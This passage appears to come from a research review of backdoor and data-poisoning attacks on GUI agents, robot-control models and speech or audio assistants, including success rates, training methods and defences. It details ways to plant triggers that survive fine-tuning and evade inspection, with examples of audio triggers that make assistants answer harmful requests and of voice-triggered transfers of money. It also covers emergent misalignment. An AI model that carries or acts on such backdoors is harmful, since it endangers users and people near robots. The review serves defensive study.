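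The five models succeeded in 85.6% to 86.8% of clean steps, compared with 85.8% for a clean model. Kou and colleagues report attack success rates of 98.1% to 100%, but these may be somewhat optimistic, because the models carried out the attacker's action 85.8% to 100% of the time in a later test with 1,000 triggered steps per version. The pop-up result may not be due entirely to the backdoor because, as Kou and colleagues point out, agents without one may follow pop-ups too.

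An attacker may be able to poison fine-tuning data without changing any text. *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (2025) describes an attack that adds a few imperceptibly altered screenshots to a phone agent's fine-tuning data. When the trigger appears, the attack changes both the agent's action and its stated reason. A user who reads that reason might therefore see nothing that contradicts the wrong action.

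A harmful action is easier to spot when it does not fit the current screen, so the poisoned agent in *AdapAction* (2026) chooses one that suits the screen and the user's instruction instead of always giving the same command. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on AITZ and AndroidControl and preserved the agent's ordinary performance.

Luo and colleagues studied how an attacker could remotely activate a backdoor in a phone agent. Their triggers are the icons of well-known apps in notifications, so the attacker can activate it by sending the user an ordinary message or friend request. Different icons produce different actions, such as clicking a chosen point or declaring the task complete too early. With three icons, the attack succeeded 90.2% to 95.9% of the time on four agents, compared with 36.6% to 82.4% for simple poisoning with the same kind of trigger. The stronger attack requires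 the attacker to control training, because a separate stage first teaches the model to tell the small icons apart.

On clean steps, the poisoned agents scored 0.1 to 3.6 points lower than the originals. The whole-task scores are a poor measure of the damage, since even the unpoisoned agents completed only 0% to 12% of tasks. False activations are a more visible problem. With up to nine icons as triggers, harmless notifications set off an unwanted action 11.0% to 25.4% of the time. At those rates, a user who received 20 such notifications while the agent was working would see about two to five unwanted actions on average, though Luo and colleagues call the rates low.

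In *SlowBA*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) made an agent respond slowly rather than click in the wrong place. They attacked GUI-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from the reward each one receives. They first taught the model to write long reasoning before acting. They then rewarded long answers when a certain pop-up appeared and penalised very long ones when it did not. This is a training-level attack, since the attacker sets the rewards.

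On web tasks, the average response grew from 158 tokens without the pop-up to 722 with it, and response time rose by 67%. Both stages were necessary. After the first stage alone, responses were long with or without the pop-up, and after the second alone, they were short in both cases.

The attack also made the agent less accurate on the web, which weakens the claim that it affects only speed. Its accuracy on clean web pages was 63.1%, compared with 67.5% for the original agent. With the pop-up present, the figures were 49.3% and 60.5%. On desktop screens, the pop-up made hardly any difference.

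Li and colleagues also tested the agent on a real Chinese railway website, whereas most of the other results come from recorded screens. Buying a ticket took 15.5 seconds with the pop-up and 9.0 seconds without it. The delay could make a user miss a seat on a train that sells out in seconds, but it would matter little for most other tasks.

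## Robot control

Poisoning can make a robot break things or hurt people, whereas the risks with screen agents include deleted files and leaked data. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into a robot's movements. Its output controls the motors, while driving models that give advice in words need other software to act on it.

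### From demonstrations to movements

For a typical robot arm, a VLA outputs seven numbers at each step:

$$a=(\Delta x,\;\Delta y,\;\Delta z,\;\Delta\theta_x,\;\Delta\theta_y,\;\Delta\theta_z,\;g).$$

The first three numbers move the hand, the next three rotate it, and $g$ opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and treats each interval as a token, so fine-tuning can use the same loss as for captions. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs the numbers directly, eight steps at a time, and training reduces their distance from the recorded movement.

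The training examples are demonstrations in which an operator steers a robot arm through a task while software records the images, the instruction and the movement at every step. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce those movements. An attacker can poison the data by adding demonstrations in which a trigger is present and the arm does something else.

Each movement a robot makes changes what its camera sees next, so small errors can add up over hundreds of steps. An attacker can therefore make a robot fail fairly easily. Making it carry out a different task is much harder, because the model has to get every stage of that task right.

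Researchers call an attack untargeted if it only has to make the task fail, and targeted if the robot has to do something the attacker chose. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting these backdoors, illustrates the difference with three attacks on one simulated task, in which a robot should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under the attack from *BadVLA* (2025), the robot moves away from both items. Under DropVLA, it approaches one of them, but its gripper opens. Under GoBA, it picks up and carries off a "toxic box", the object that serves as the trigger.

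### Making a robot fail

*BadVLA* describes an untargeted, training-level attack with two stages. The first trains the part of the model that processes images. If $x_i$ is an ordinary input, $x'_i$ the same input with the trigger, and $f$ the vectors that the model computes from them, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_i)-f_{\text{original}}(x_i)\rVert^2-\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x'_i)-f(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

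The first term keeps the vectors for ordinary inputs close to those of the original model. The second term is subtracted, so training pushes the vectors for triggered inputs away from those for ordinary inputs. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations.

The demonstrations in this attack all show correct movements. The later parts of the model learn to control the robot only from ordinary vectors, so the robot moves erratically when the trigger produces unfamiliar ones.

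The main tests used OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten household tasks. When the trigger was a block of pixels, the poisoned models completed 95.0% to 96.7% of tasks without the trigger and none with it. A red mug and a red stick worked almost as well as triggers. Without a trigger, the poisoned models' success rates were at most five percentage points below the unpoisoned model's. That would be a difference of three trials, since each test probably had 60 (every success rate in the main results is a multiple of one-sixtieth).

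*BadVLA* also tried ordinary data poisoning, which left the model unable to complete any task, even without the trigger. This result is weak evidence against data-level attacks in general, because the poisoned examples paired the trigger with random movements.

Bühler and Schutera (2026) later disabled a real robot with poisoned data alone in *!Imperio, smolVLA*. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small open model, to place a Lego brick on a black square. The training set had 320 clean demonstrations and up to three poisoned ones, in which the instruction began with "!Imperio" and the arm went to a fixed position.

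With three poisoned demonstrations, the robot failed in all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the trigger word. Without the word, it still succeeded about half the time, as the unpoisoned model did. The word was always at the start of the instruction in training, but the attack also worked when the word was in the middle or at the end.

Part of this effect came from the strange word itself, whose presence in the instruction lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%. The three poisoned demonstrations account for the remaining drop from 27.8% to zero, which is still a large effect for so little data.

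A reviewer could have found these demonstrations easily, because each one repeats a single camera image for its full 15 seconds. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, argue that demonstrations of openly dangerous behaviour are trivial to detect by inspection, but this is true only if somebody inspects them. Bühler and Schutera cite a public collection of 22,900 demonstrations, to which an attacker would have to add about 230 to match their poisoning rate. Watching the whole collection would take about 95 hours if each demonstration lasted 15 seconds. A company could do this, but a volunteer project might not.

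Rathbun and colleagues also describe a way to evade inspection. Some developers create extra demonstrations from real recordings using a world model, which generates synthetic video of a robot at work. The researchers imperceptibly altered the real video frames so that the world model would generate dangerous demonstrations from recordings that looked safe. They produced a working backdoor this way only in a robot trained by reinforcement learning, and offer a proof of concept for VLAs.

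### Making a robot carry out a chosen movement

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (November 2025) compared existing attacks on three VLAs and concluded that nearly all the attacks only made the robot fail or stop moving. They also introduced a targeted attack, BackdoorVLA. Its poisoned demonstrations add an object to the scene, such as a popcorn container, and the phrase "\*magic\*" to the instruction, and pair them with a complete sequence of movements for another task. The attack uses the ordinary training loss, so an attacker could carry it out by supplying data alone.

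With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, the robot completed the chosen sequence in 75.4% of triggered trials on OpenVLA, 51.6% on SpatialVLA and 48.2% on π0-fast. The three models averaged only 28.1% on LIBERO's longer tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate to the variety of those tasks and the small number of demonstrations for each.

The phrase alone had an average success rate of 66.7%, compared with 58.4% for the phrase and object together and 46.2% for the object alone. On one set of tasks with OpenVLA, the object alone succeeded 5.3% of the time, while the phrase succeeded every time. Text was also the stronger trigger in the captioning and driving experiments.

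Targeted success also depended on the length of training, rising at first and then declining. Li and colleagues suggest that long training strengthens the clean behaviour at the expense of the backdoor. For each model, they chose a training length that gave good results with a reasonable amount of compute. An attacker who controls only the training data could not make that choice.

### Failure and control at 1% poisoning

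In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) studied targeted attacks that use less poison. In most of their tests, the trigger is an object, and the attack aims to make the robot pick it up and put it on a plate or in a basket, whatever the instruction asks for. In one experiment, they replaced five of 500 demonstrations (1%) with poisoned ones. OpenVLA-OFT then completed the attacker's chosen movement in 86.4% of triggered trials on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and the instructed task in 95.2% of ordinary trials. Across four models and all four sets of LIBERO tasks, the attack achieved the attacker's chosen result 78.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the strongest earlier method.

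They also measured how often the robot failed the instructed task when the trigger object was present. The table gives averages over the four sets of tasks.

| Training | OpenVLA, instructed task failed | OpenVLA, chosen movement completed | OpenVLA-OFT, instructed task failed | OpenVLA-OFT, chosen movement completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 32.3% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GoBA | 94.2% | 7.7% | 79.5% | 17.2% |
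| BackdoorVLA | 93.7% | 10.6% | 70.3% | 16.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 98.8% | 75.3% | 94.7% | 79.0% |

Failure alone is a weak measure of an attack because an unpoisoned OpenVLA already fails on 32.3% of tasks when the object is present. Most of these failures are unrelated to the object, since published tests without it give a failure rate of 23.5%. Counting every failed trial as a successful attack would therefore include many tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues used such a measure for BadVLA and acknowledge the problem.

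An attack can also make the robot fail without giving the attacker control of it. GoBA made OpenVLA fail almost every time but produced the attacker's chosen movement in only 7.7% of trials. In the LIBERO-Spatial tests, the robot nearly always approached the trigger object under every attack. On OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA then failed mostly between lifting the object and releasing it, while BackdoorVLA failed mostly between releasing it and leaving it stable on the plate.

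Huang and colleagues improved on this in two ways. First, they adjusted the trigger object's surface, size and position on a computer until it drew the unmodified model's attention and steered the model towards the chosen result. Second, they trained one set of LoRA weights on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, then merged both into a single model. Separate training was meant to stop the many clean demonstrations from overriding the effect of the few poisoned ones. When the two kinds were mixed in training, they pulled the weights in conflicting directions 68% of the time.

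The design of the trigger object contributed more to the attack's success than the training method did. On LIBERO-Spatial, the attack on OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 20.4% of the time with a plain object and the full training method, and 68.8% of the time with the designed object and a single set of LoRA weights.

Designing the object requires a copy of the starting model but no control over the victim's training, so an attacker who controls only the training data might get a good part of the effect. However, the researchers controlled the training in every test, and the version with one set of weights had a success rate of 89.2% on ordinary tasks, six points lower than the full method.

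The new attack's margin over earlier attacks may be somewhat inflated on OpenVLA-OFT, because the new attack started from a model already fine-tuned on clean demonstrations, whereas the earlier ones started from the original OpenVLA weights. BackdoorVLA also had a different target movement here than in its original tests, so the lower poisoning rate may not be the only reason its success on OpenVLA fell from 75.4% to 10.6%.

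### Backdoors planted before fine-tuning

A backdoor can also enter a VLA before the user begins task-specific fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, February 2026) studies an attacker who poisons a base model and distributes it. Users then fine-tune the model on their own clean demonstrations, which the attacker never sees. The paper uses this attack, called INFUSE, to test whether ordinary fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

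The trigger never appears in clean data, so clean fine-tuning does not directly teach the model to ignore it. The backdoor fades only if the weights that produce it change for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part of it changed. The vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements and the part that reads the arm's joint positions.

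The INFUSE attack trains only the stable parts of the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, its average attack success rate was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA.

A comparison of three versions of INFUSE found that the backdoor's survival depended on which parts of the model the poisoned training changed. After clean fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 42.2% when the poisoned training had changed the whole model, and 10.8% when it had changed only the parts that users' fine-tuning alters most. The whole-model version also changed the stable parts, but it probably stored some of the backdoor in parts that fine-tuning later overwrote. Similarly, backdoors in screen agents survived clean fine-tuning best when the poisoned training had changed the vision encoder.

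These success rates measure failure, not a chosen movement, though the formula tries to correct for ordinary failures. If $s$ and $s_t$ are the poisoned model's task success rates without and with the trigger, and $c$ and $c_t$ are those of an unpoisoned model, then

$$\text{attack success rate}=\left(1-\frac{s_t}{c_t}\right)\times\frac{s}{c},$$

with a maximum of 100%. *BadVLA* introduced the same measure. It can give credit to an attack that merely damages the model. In one of the INFUSE comparisons, the robot succeeded 76.0% of the time without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger had no harmful effect, but the formula gives an attack success rate of 15.3% because the model was worse than an unpoisoned one in both conditions.

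Task success rates are easier to interpret, and they also show a gap between the attacks. After clean fine-tuning, the trigger reduced average success from 95.0% to 3.1% under INFUSE and from 87.1% to 62.2% under BadVLA.

The choice of parts does not fully explain why BadVLA did so badly, because BadVLA also puts its backdoor in the part that processes images, which Zhou and colleagues found to be stable. It may have done badly partly because it relies on unfamiliar vectors to disrupt the rest of the model, instead of training the rest of the model to respond to the trigger in a particular way. Clean fine-tuning could make the rest of the model better at handling these vectors.

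*BadVLA* itself reports much better persistence, with attack success rates of 71.2% to 100% after poisoned models were fine-tuned on new sets of LIBERO tasks. The results may conflict because the two studies updated different parts of the model during clean fine-tuning. If the image-processing part stayed frozen, as it does in the second stage of the BadVLA attack, the separation between ordinary and triggered inputs would remain. Neither result shows how often such backdoors survive in general.

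Targeted behaviour can also persist through clean fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned OpenVLA-OFT for another 5,000 steps on clean data, and the rate of attacker-chosen movements fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the decline may be a general loss of skill. *ATAAT* (2026) argues, in line with INFUSE, that a backdoor will persist if the attacker stores it in parameters that clean fine-tuning rarely updates. The section on finding poisoned data and repairing models covers clean fine-tuning as a remedy.

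### Simulations, recorded frames and real robots

Most of these results come from closed-loop tests in simulators, where researchers can run hundreds of trials. Huang and colleagues ran 500 trials with the trigger and 500 without it for each model and set of tasks. Simulators leave out much of the noise in real cameras and motors, so an attack that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. TabVLA, which makes the gripper open, succeeded more than 90% of the time on π0-fast in simulation but only 20% of the time when Li and colleagues tried it on a real robot.

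An open-loop test on recorded camera frames takes fewer resources. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, used one to test backdoors that one word in the instruction activates and another cancels. The activating word works only together with a small change to the arm's recorded starting position, a type of trigger taken from *State Backdoor* (2026). They poisoned 20% of SmolVLA's demonstrations and tested the model on 100 held-out frames. An attack counted as successful if the first predicted movement was close enough to the one the attacker wanted. The two versions with a cancelling word succeeded 63% to 71% of the time, and the cancelling word reduced this to zero.

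Like the open-loop driving tests, this test does not show what the robot would actually do. It could overstate an attack from which the robot would recover, or miss one like BadVLA, in which the arm starts normally and gradually goes off course. Syeda and Elmahallawy also checked the model's predictions for the next 50 steps, and in one version about two-thirds of the steps matched the attacker's target. However, the model still made these predictions from a single frame, with no feedback from the camera.

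In the Lego experiment, when Bühler and Schutera added only one poisoned demonstration, the trigger word hardly changed how well the model's predictions matched recorded movements. The match stayed at about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the real arm, however, success with the trigger word was only 6.7%, compared with 27.8% for the unpoisoned model. Small errors that barely affected the match with recorded movements were enough to make the robot miss.

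Syeda and Elmahallawy's paper includes photographs of a real robot arm going off course and returning to its task. They scripted those movements to illustrate the idea, and no poisoned model controlled the arm. Four other studies ran poisoned models on real robots, all with simple tabletop tasks.

| Study | Task success without trigger, unpoisoned | Task success without trigger, poisoned | Result with trigger |
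|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | about 50% | about 50% | 0% task success |
| Li and colleagues | – | 60.0% | 50.0% completed the chosen movement |
| Zhou and colleagues | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% task success |
| Huang and colleagues | 62.5% | 60.0% | 57.5% completed the chosen movement |

These robots often failed even without poison, which makes untargeted attacks hard to judge. Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.8%, but in one of their three tasks the unpoisoned robot succeeded only 18% of the time. On that task, the trigger, a mug, reduced the poisoned robot's success rate from 18% to 2%. This counts as an attack success rate of 88.9% because the formula measures the relative drop. The unpoisoned robot's success rate barely changed when the mug was in view, so the mug was not simply getting in the way.

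The targeted results are more convincing, since a robot told to put a toy apple in a bowl is unlikely to put a cup on a plate by accident. Huang and colleagues used 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, and the robot completed the chosen movement in 46 of 80 triggered trials. The rate ranged from 40% to 70% across tasks, with only 20 trials per task. The robot also failed the instructed task in 72 of the 80 trials. The unpoisoned robot failed in 37.5% of trials without the cup, but Huang and colleagues do not report how often it failed with the cup in view.

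## Speech recognition and audio assistants

Many robots, cars and phones take spoken instructions. A poisoned speech model can change these instructions, or the replies to them, when the microphone picks up a particular sound. The trigger can be a car horn, background noise or the way a person talks, so the attacker doesn't need the pictures or typed text that activate backdoors in VLMs.

### How speech models work

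Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, turns recordings into text. Software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An encoder turns the spectrogram into vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already written. Fine-tuning uses pairs of recordings and transcripts, with the same kind of loss as for captions.

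An audio language model answers spoken requests directly. It is built like a VLM, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder and a connector in place of the projector.

Many voice assistants send a transcript from a model such as Whisper to a text-only language model. The transcript leaves out the speaker's pace, mood and voice. An audio language model can detect these, so poisoned fine-tuning could make any of them a trigger for harmful behaviour.

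### Adding a phrase to the transcript

*Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) illustrates a data-level attack with an imagined company that wants a voice-controlled vehicle to fetch equipment in a robotics laboratory. The company downloads a dataset of spoken instructions and fine-tunes Whisper on it, unaware that an attacker has poisoned the data.

Seven people each recorded the same 100 instructions for the dataset. The researchers added noisy copies of the training recordings and background noise with an empty transcript, which brought the training set to 1,700 samples. They then poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. Each poisoned recording had a trigger sound at the start or end, and its transcript had an extra phrase.

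The five triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, a forklift's reversing alarm repeated two times, and the same alarm repeated three times. The phrases ranged from "reboot" to "move forward and stop". The researchers tried every combination of sound, phrase and poisoning rate five times, which took 500 fine-tuning runs. They used Whisper Tiny, the smallest version of the model, with 39 million parameters.

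At a 5% poisoning rate, or about 85 samples, the extra phrase appeared roughly 90% of the time when the trigger came just before or after speech. Most trigger sounds worked about as well when played alone, but the hydraulic lift barely reached 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suggest that the lift sounded too much like the background noise in the training data. This is plausible because the empty transcripts had taught the model to write nothing when it received only noise.

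If somebody honks a horn near the waiting vehicle, the poisoned model could insert "move forward and stop" into the transcript, and the vehicle could drive into a person in front of it. Horns and reversing alarms are common in industrial buildings, so this could happen without the attacker being there.

The study did not include a vehicle, and the researchers combined the sounds with speech digitally instead of playing them through a loudspeaker. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, used everyday sounds such as sirens and barking, and their attack also worked in physical tests, which suggests that such sounds can work as triggers outside a computer. However, they planted the backdoor in a general speech model before task-specific fine-tuning, and it made the model perform badly instead of inserting a chosen phrase.

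### Errors on clean speech

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the model got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number actually spoken. If a user says "bring the ball to Pepper" (Pepper is a robot) and the transcript adds "turn left", the model has added two words to the five spoken, so the error rate is 40%.

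On clean recordings, the poisoned model's error rate was about 1%, and a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison differed by less than half a percentage point. This suggests that the poisoned model rarely added the extra phrase without the trigger, since doing so would have added errors.

However, the clean test used only 70 recordings, with the same speakers and list of instructions as the training data. It therefore doesn't show whether the poisoned model still transcribed other speakers and sentences as accurately as before.

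### Filtering out sounds that are not speech

Bartolini and colleagues also tested a defence that uses Silero VAD, a public voice activity detector, to estimate how likely each short chunk of a recording is to contain speech. The defence removes chunks with low scores before Whisper receives the recording.

The researchers tested the filter on five models, each trained with 2% of its data poisoned using a different sound and phrase. The filter almost eliminated the attacks that used the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. It did worst with a car horn straight after speech, reducing the attack's success rate only from about 90% to about 60%. The detector's score for each chunk of audio depends partly on the chunks before it, so a long spoken sentence may have made it more likely to classify the horn as speech.

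The filter also removed some real speech. With the most aggressive settings, the word error rate on clean recordings rose from 1% to as much as 9.5%. The settings the researchers recommend as a compromise raised it to 4%. In a vehicle that acts on voice commands, such errors could themselves be dangerous.

### Replacing the whole transcript

An attack that replaces the whole transcript is harder to trigger with one short sound. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tried to make a small audio language model write "This is a malicious sentence" instead of the correct transcript. A single typewriter click of about a fifth of a second did not work. The attack succeeded only when the clicks continued throughout the recording.

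Fortier and colleagues explain that a short sound influences only the nearby part of a transcript. This may be why a single finger snap was enough in the Whisper study, where the model only had to add a phrase next to the sound.

With repeated clicks and a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 90.8% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the audio encoder. The poisoned models had a word error rate of 2.0% to 4.4% on clean speech, slightly lower than the 2.5% to 5.5% for models trained only on clean data.

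The researchers then used poisoned data to train one part of the model at a time, keeping clean weights in the others. The success rate was 95.9% when they trained only the encoder, 59.0% when they trained only the connector, and 0% when they trained only the language model. In an unpoisoned model, the vectors for a recording were almost the same with and without the clicks, so the language model had little to respond to.

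However, developers cannot rely on a fixed encoder for protection. When the connector and language model were trained together on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time even though the encoder was clean. The connector had probably learned to amplify the small differences that remained.

### Changing how an assistant responds

In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) poisoned audio language models to make them comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o on spoken requests about subjects such as fraud and malware. Most of the training answers were refusals, but for 5% of the requests (at most 100 recordings), the researchers altered the sound and supplied an answer that complied. They also added 1,000 ordinary conversations to help the models keep their general abilities.

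They tested five kinds of trigger. The table gives averages over the three models, first on AudioSafe, which supplied the training requests, and then on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

| Trigger | AudioSafe, harmful answer with trigger | AudioSafe, refusal without trigger | AdvBench, harmful answer with trigger | AdvBench, refusal without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
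| Emotion | 100% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 98.9% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 89.6% | 6.7% | 70.3% |

Speed, emotion and noise were reliable triggers. Emotion needed the least poisoned data, with success rates above 90% on all three models at a 3% poisoning rate. The altered sound itself probably contributed little to these rates, but checking this would require knowing how often an unpoisoned model complies with the same recordings, which the main results do not include.

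Changing the volume failed completely as a trigger. The models gave harmful answers to recordings with altered volume less often than they failed to refuse normal recordings. Lin and colleagues conclude that audio encoders are not very sensitive to loudness.

The accent results ranged from 34.3% on Qwen2-Audio to 78.2% on MiniCPM-o. The 53.0% average on AdvBench is misleading, because the same models also failed to refuse 45.3% of AdvBench requests without the accent. On unfamiliar requests, the poison seems to have weakened refusals in general, and the accent made little difference.

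Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without an attacker. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports this effect in three audio models fine-tuned on harmless recordings. The section on loss of safety behaviour discusses this problem.

The study's "clean accuracy" is the share of harmful requests that the models refused when the trigger was absent. A model could score 100% on this measure and still have become worse at answering ordinary questions. Lin and colleagues also show that training loss followed almost the same course with and without poison, so somebody watching the training run might notice nothing. This comparison does not measure the quality of ordinary answers either.

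In the Whisper study, the poisoned model puts words in the transcript that nobody spoke, and a user who reads the transcript could spot them. The poisoned assistants, by contrast, can understand a request correctly and still answer it when they should refuse. This benefits a speaker who knows the trigger. An ordinary customer who happens to talk fast would probably notice nothing, because the assistant is supposed to comply with harmless requests anyway.

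### Defences when the trigger is part of the speech

A filter that removes everything except speech works only if the trigger is not part of the speech itself. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one such filter, Silero VAD, cut the average success rate of attacks using a noise trigger from 88.7% to 1.3%. Attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time with the speed trigger and 76.3% with the emotion trigger.

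They also tried Fine-Mixing, which combines the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model. This reduced the emotion attack's success rate to 1.6% on average, but it left Qwen2.5-Omni refusing only 0.1% to 22% of harmful requests and often giving irrelevant or invented answers. On MiniCPM-o, the speed attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that assumes nothing about the kind of trigger. The detector alters a recording in many ways and checks whether the model's output changes. A backdoor can make the output unusually stable when the alterations destroy the words, or unusually likely to change when they leave the words intact.

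Across seven attacks, the detector's average equal error rate was 4.5%, measured at the setting where it misses triggered recordings as often as it wrongly flags clean ones. The tests used models that choose from a fixed list of labels. The method may be harder to apply to transcripts and free answers, whose wording can change for harmless reasons.

### A person's voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd et al., October 2026) showed that a training-level attack can create a backdoor that responds to one person's natural voice. The target activates the backdoor just by talking, so nobody has to alter a recording or play a sound.

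The first stage trains the model to tell speakers apart. The second trains it on the target's speech with false transcripts and other people's speech with correct ones. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech, then tested the models on other real recordings. The table shows how often the models wrote "I am hacked" instead of a transcript, and their word error rates on FLEURS, a speech dataset not used in the training.

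| Model | Target speaker | Other speakers | FLEURS errors, original model | FLEURS errors, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |

Only Parakeet, NVIDIA's speech recognition model, nearly kept its ordinary performance. Some of the extra errors could come from fine-tuning in general rather than the poisoning, because the comparison is with the original models. But the two Qwen models also wrote "I am hacked" for 26.1% and 19.5% of FLEURS recordings, which any sensible test would expose. The attack was also weaker with other voices, with success rates from 49.9% to 67.7% for four other actors on Whisper-medium.

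Whisper-medium produced the fixed phrase about as often when the researchers skipped the first stage and spent the same total time on the second, though it made more errors on clean speech. An attacker who could only supply data might therefore achieve something similar, but would need a lot of it, because the training repeated the poisoned recordings 12 times.

The attack was less successful when the false transcript depended on what the target had said. When the researchers trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a negation, it did so in 35.0% of suitable recordings. Its error rate on FLEURS rose to 19.7%.

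A more dangerous version of the attack kept the target's words and added an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93.2% of the target's recordings. When the researchers gave the altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated banking system, the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the language model behind them. At the highest rate, about 77% of the target's recordings would lead to a transfer. The agents received the instruction as part of the user's message, so they could not tell from the text that the user had never said it.

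A speech filter would not help here, since the trigger is ordinary speech. Further fine-tuning on clean recordings reduced the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium from 55.4% and 66.4% for two targets to at most 2.3%. It was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which still produced the attacker's phrase for 19.2% of one target's recordings and 45.7% of the other's after fine-tuning on one clean dataset.

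## Loss of safety behaviour beyond the training task

The poisoned models described so far misbehave when a trigger appears, or on a subject the attacker chose. Harmful training data can also change a model's behaviour much more widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because it can occur when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

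### Racist answers about faces

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, looked for the same effect in Gemma3-4B, a small open VLM with four billion parameters. Their dataset, Faces, pairs about 1,800 photographs of people with prejudiced questions and answers. One question asks whether a man is likely to be involved in drug cartels, given his style and ethnicity, and the answer says that he is. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 of these examples, without a trigger. The abstract refers to harmful "datasets", but the paper describes only this one.

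They tested the model on 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only prompts about general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. On the image questions, the original model scored 1.37 and the fine-tuned one 70.71.

The score measures how bad the answers were, not what share of them were harmful. The model answered each question three times, and only the worst answer counted. If one answer in five were harmful, the worst of three would be harmful about half the time ($1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$). The average over all three answers was 55.23, still far above the original model's score.

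Every question in Faces also has a safe answer, but the researchers do not report training a control model on those answers. Such a control would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the score. Domingues and colleagues included similar controls for 12 of the 13 harmful text datasets they tested, and found almost no misalignment in the control models. This suggests that the harmful answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, cause most of the effect.

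### LoRA rank and the share of harmful data

The small matrices that LoRA adds to a weight matrix $W$ come in pairs, $B$ and $A$:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank. The number of trained values is $r(d+k)$, so doubling the rank doubles that number.

Misalignment on image questions rose from 39.12 at rank 8 to 70.71 at rank 128, then only slightly further, to 71.38 at rank 256. An attacker who only supplies data does not choose the rank, so the damage would depend partly on the victim's settings.

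Gulati and Raval also mixed harmful examples with benign ones at rank 128. They report a score of 39.12 when 10% of the data was harmful (150 examples, if the total stayed at 1,500) and 70.71 when all of it was. However, they report exactly the same score and margin of error (39.12 ± 1.51) for the 10% model as for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful data. Two different experiments are unlikely to match so precisely, so one of the results may be a copying error. The experiment needs to be repeated to confirm that 10% is enough.

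A reviewer who read a few of the Faces answers would probably reject the dataset. Data with less obvious problems might have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and found slightly more misalignment when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. Gulati and Raval did not test subtle errors in a VLM.

### Higher scores with images

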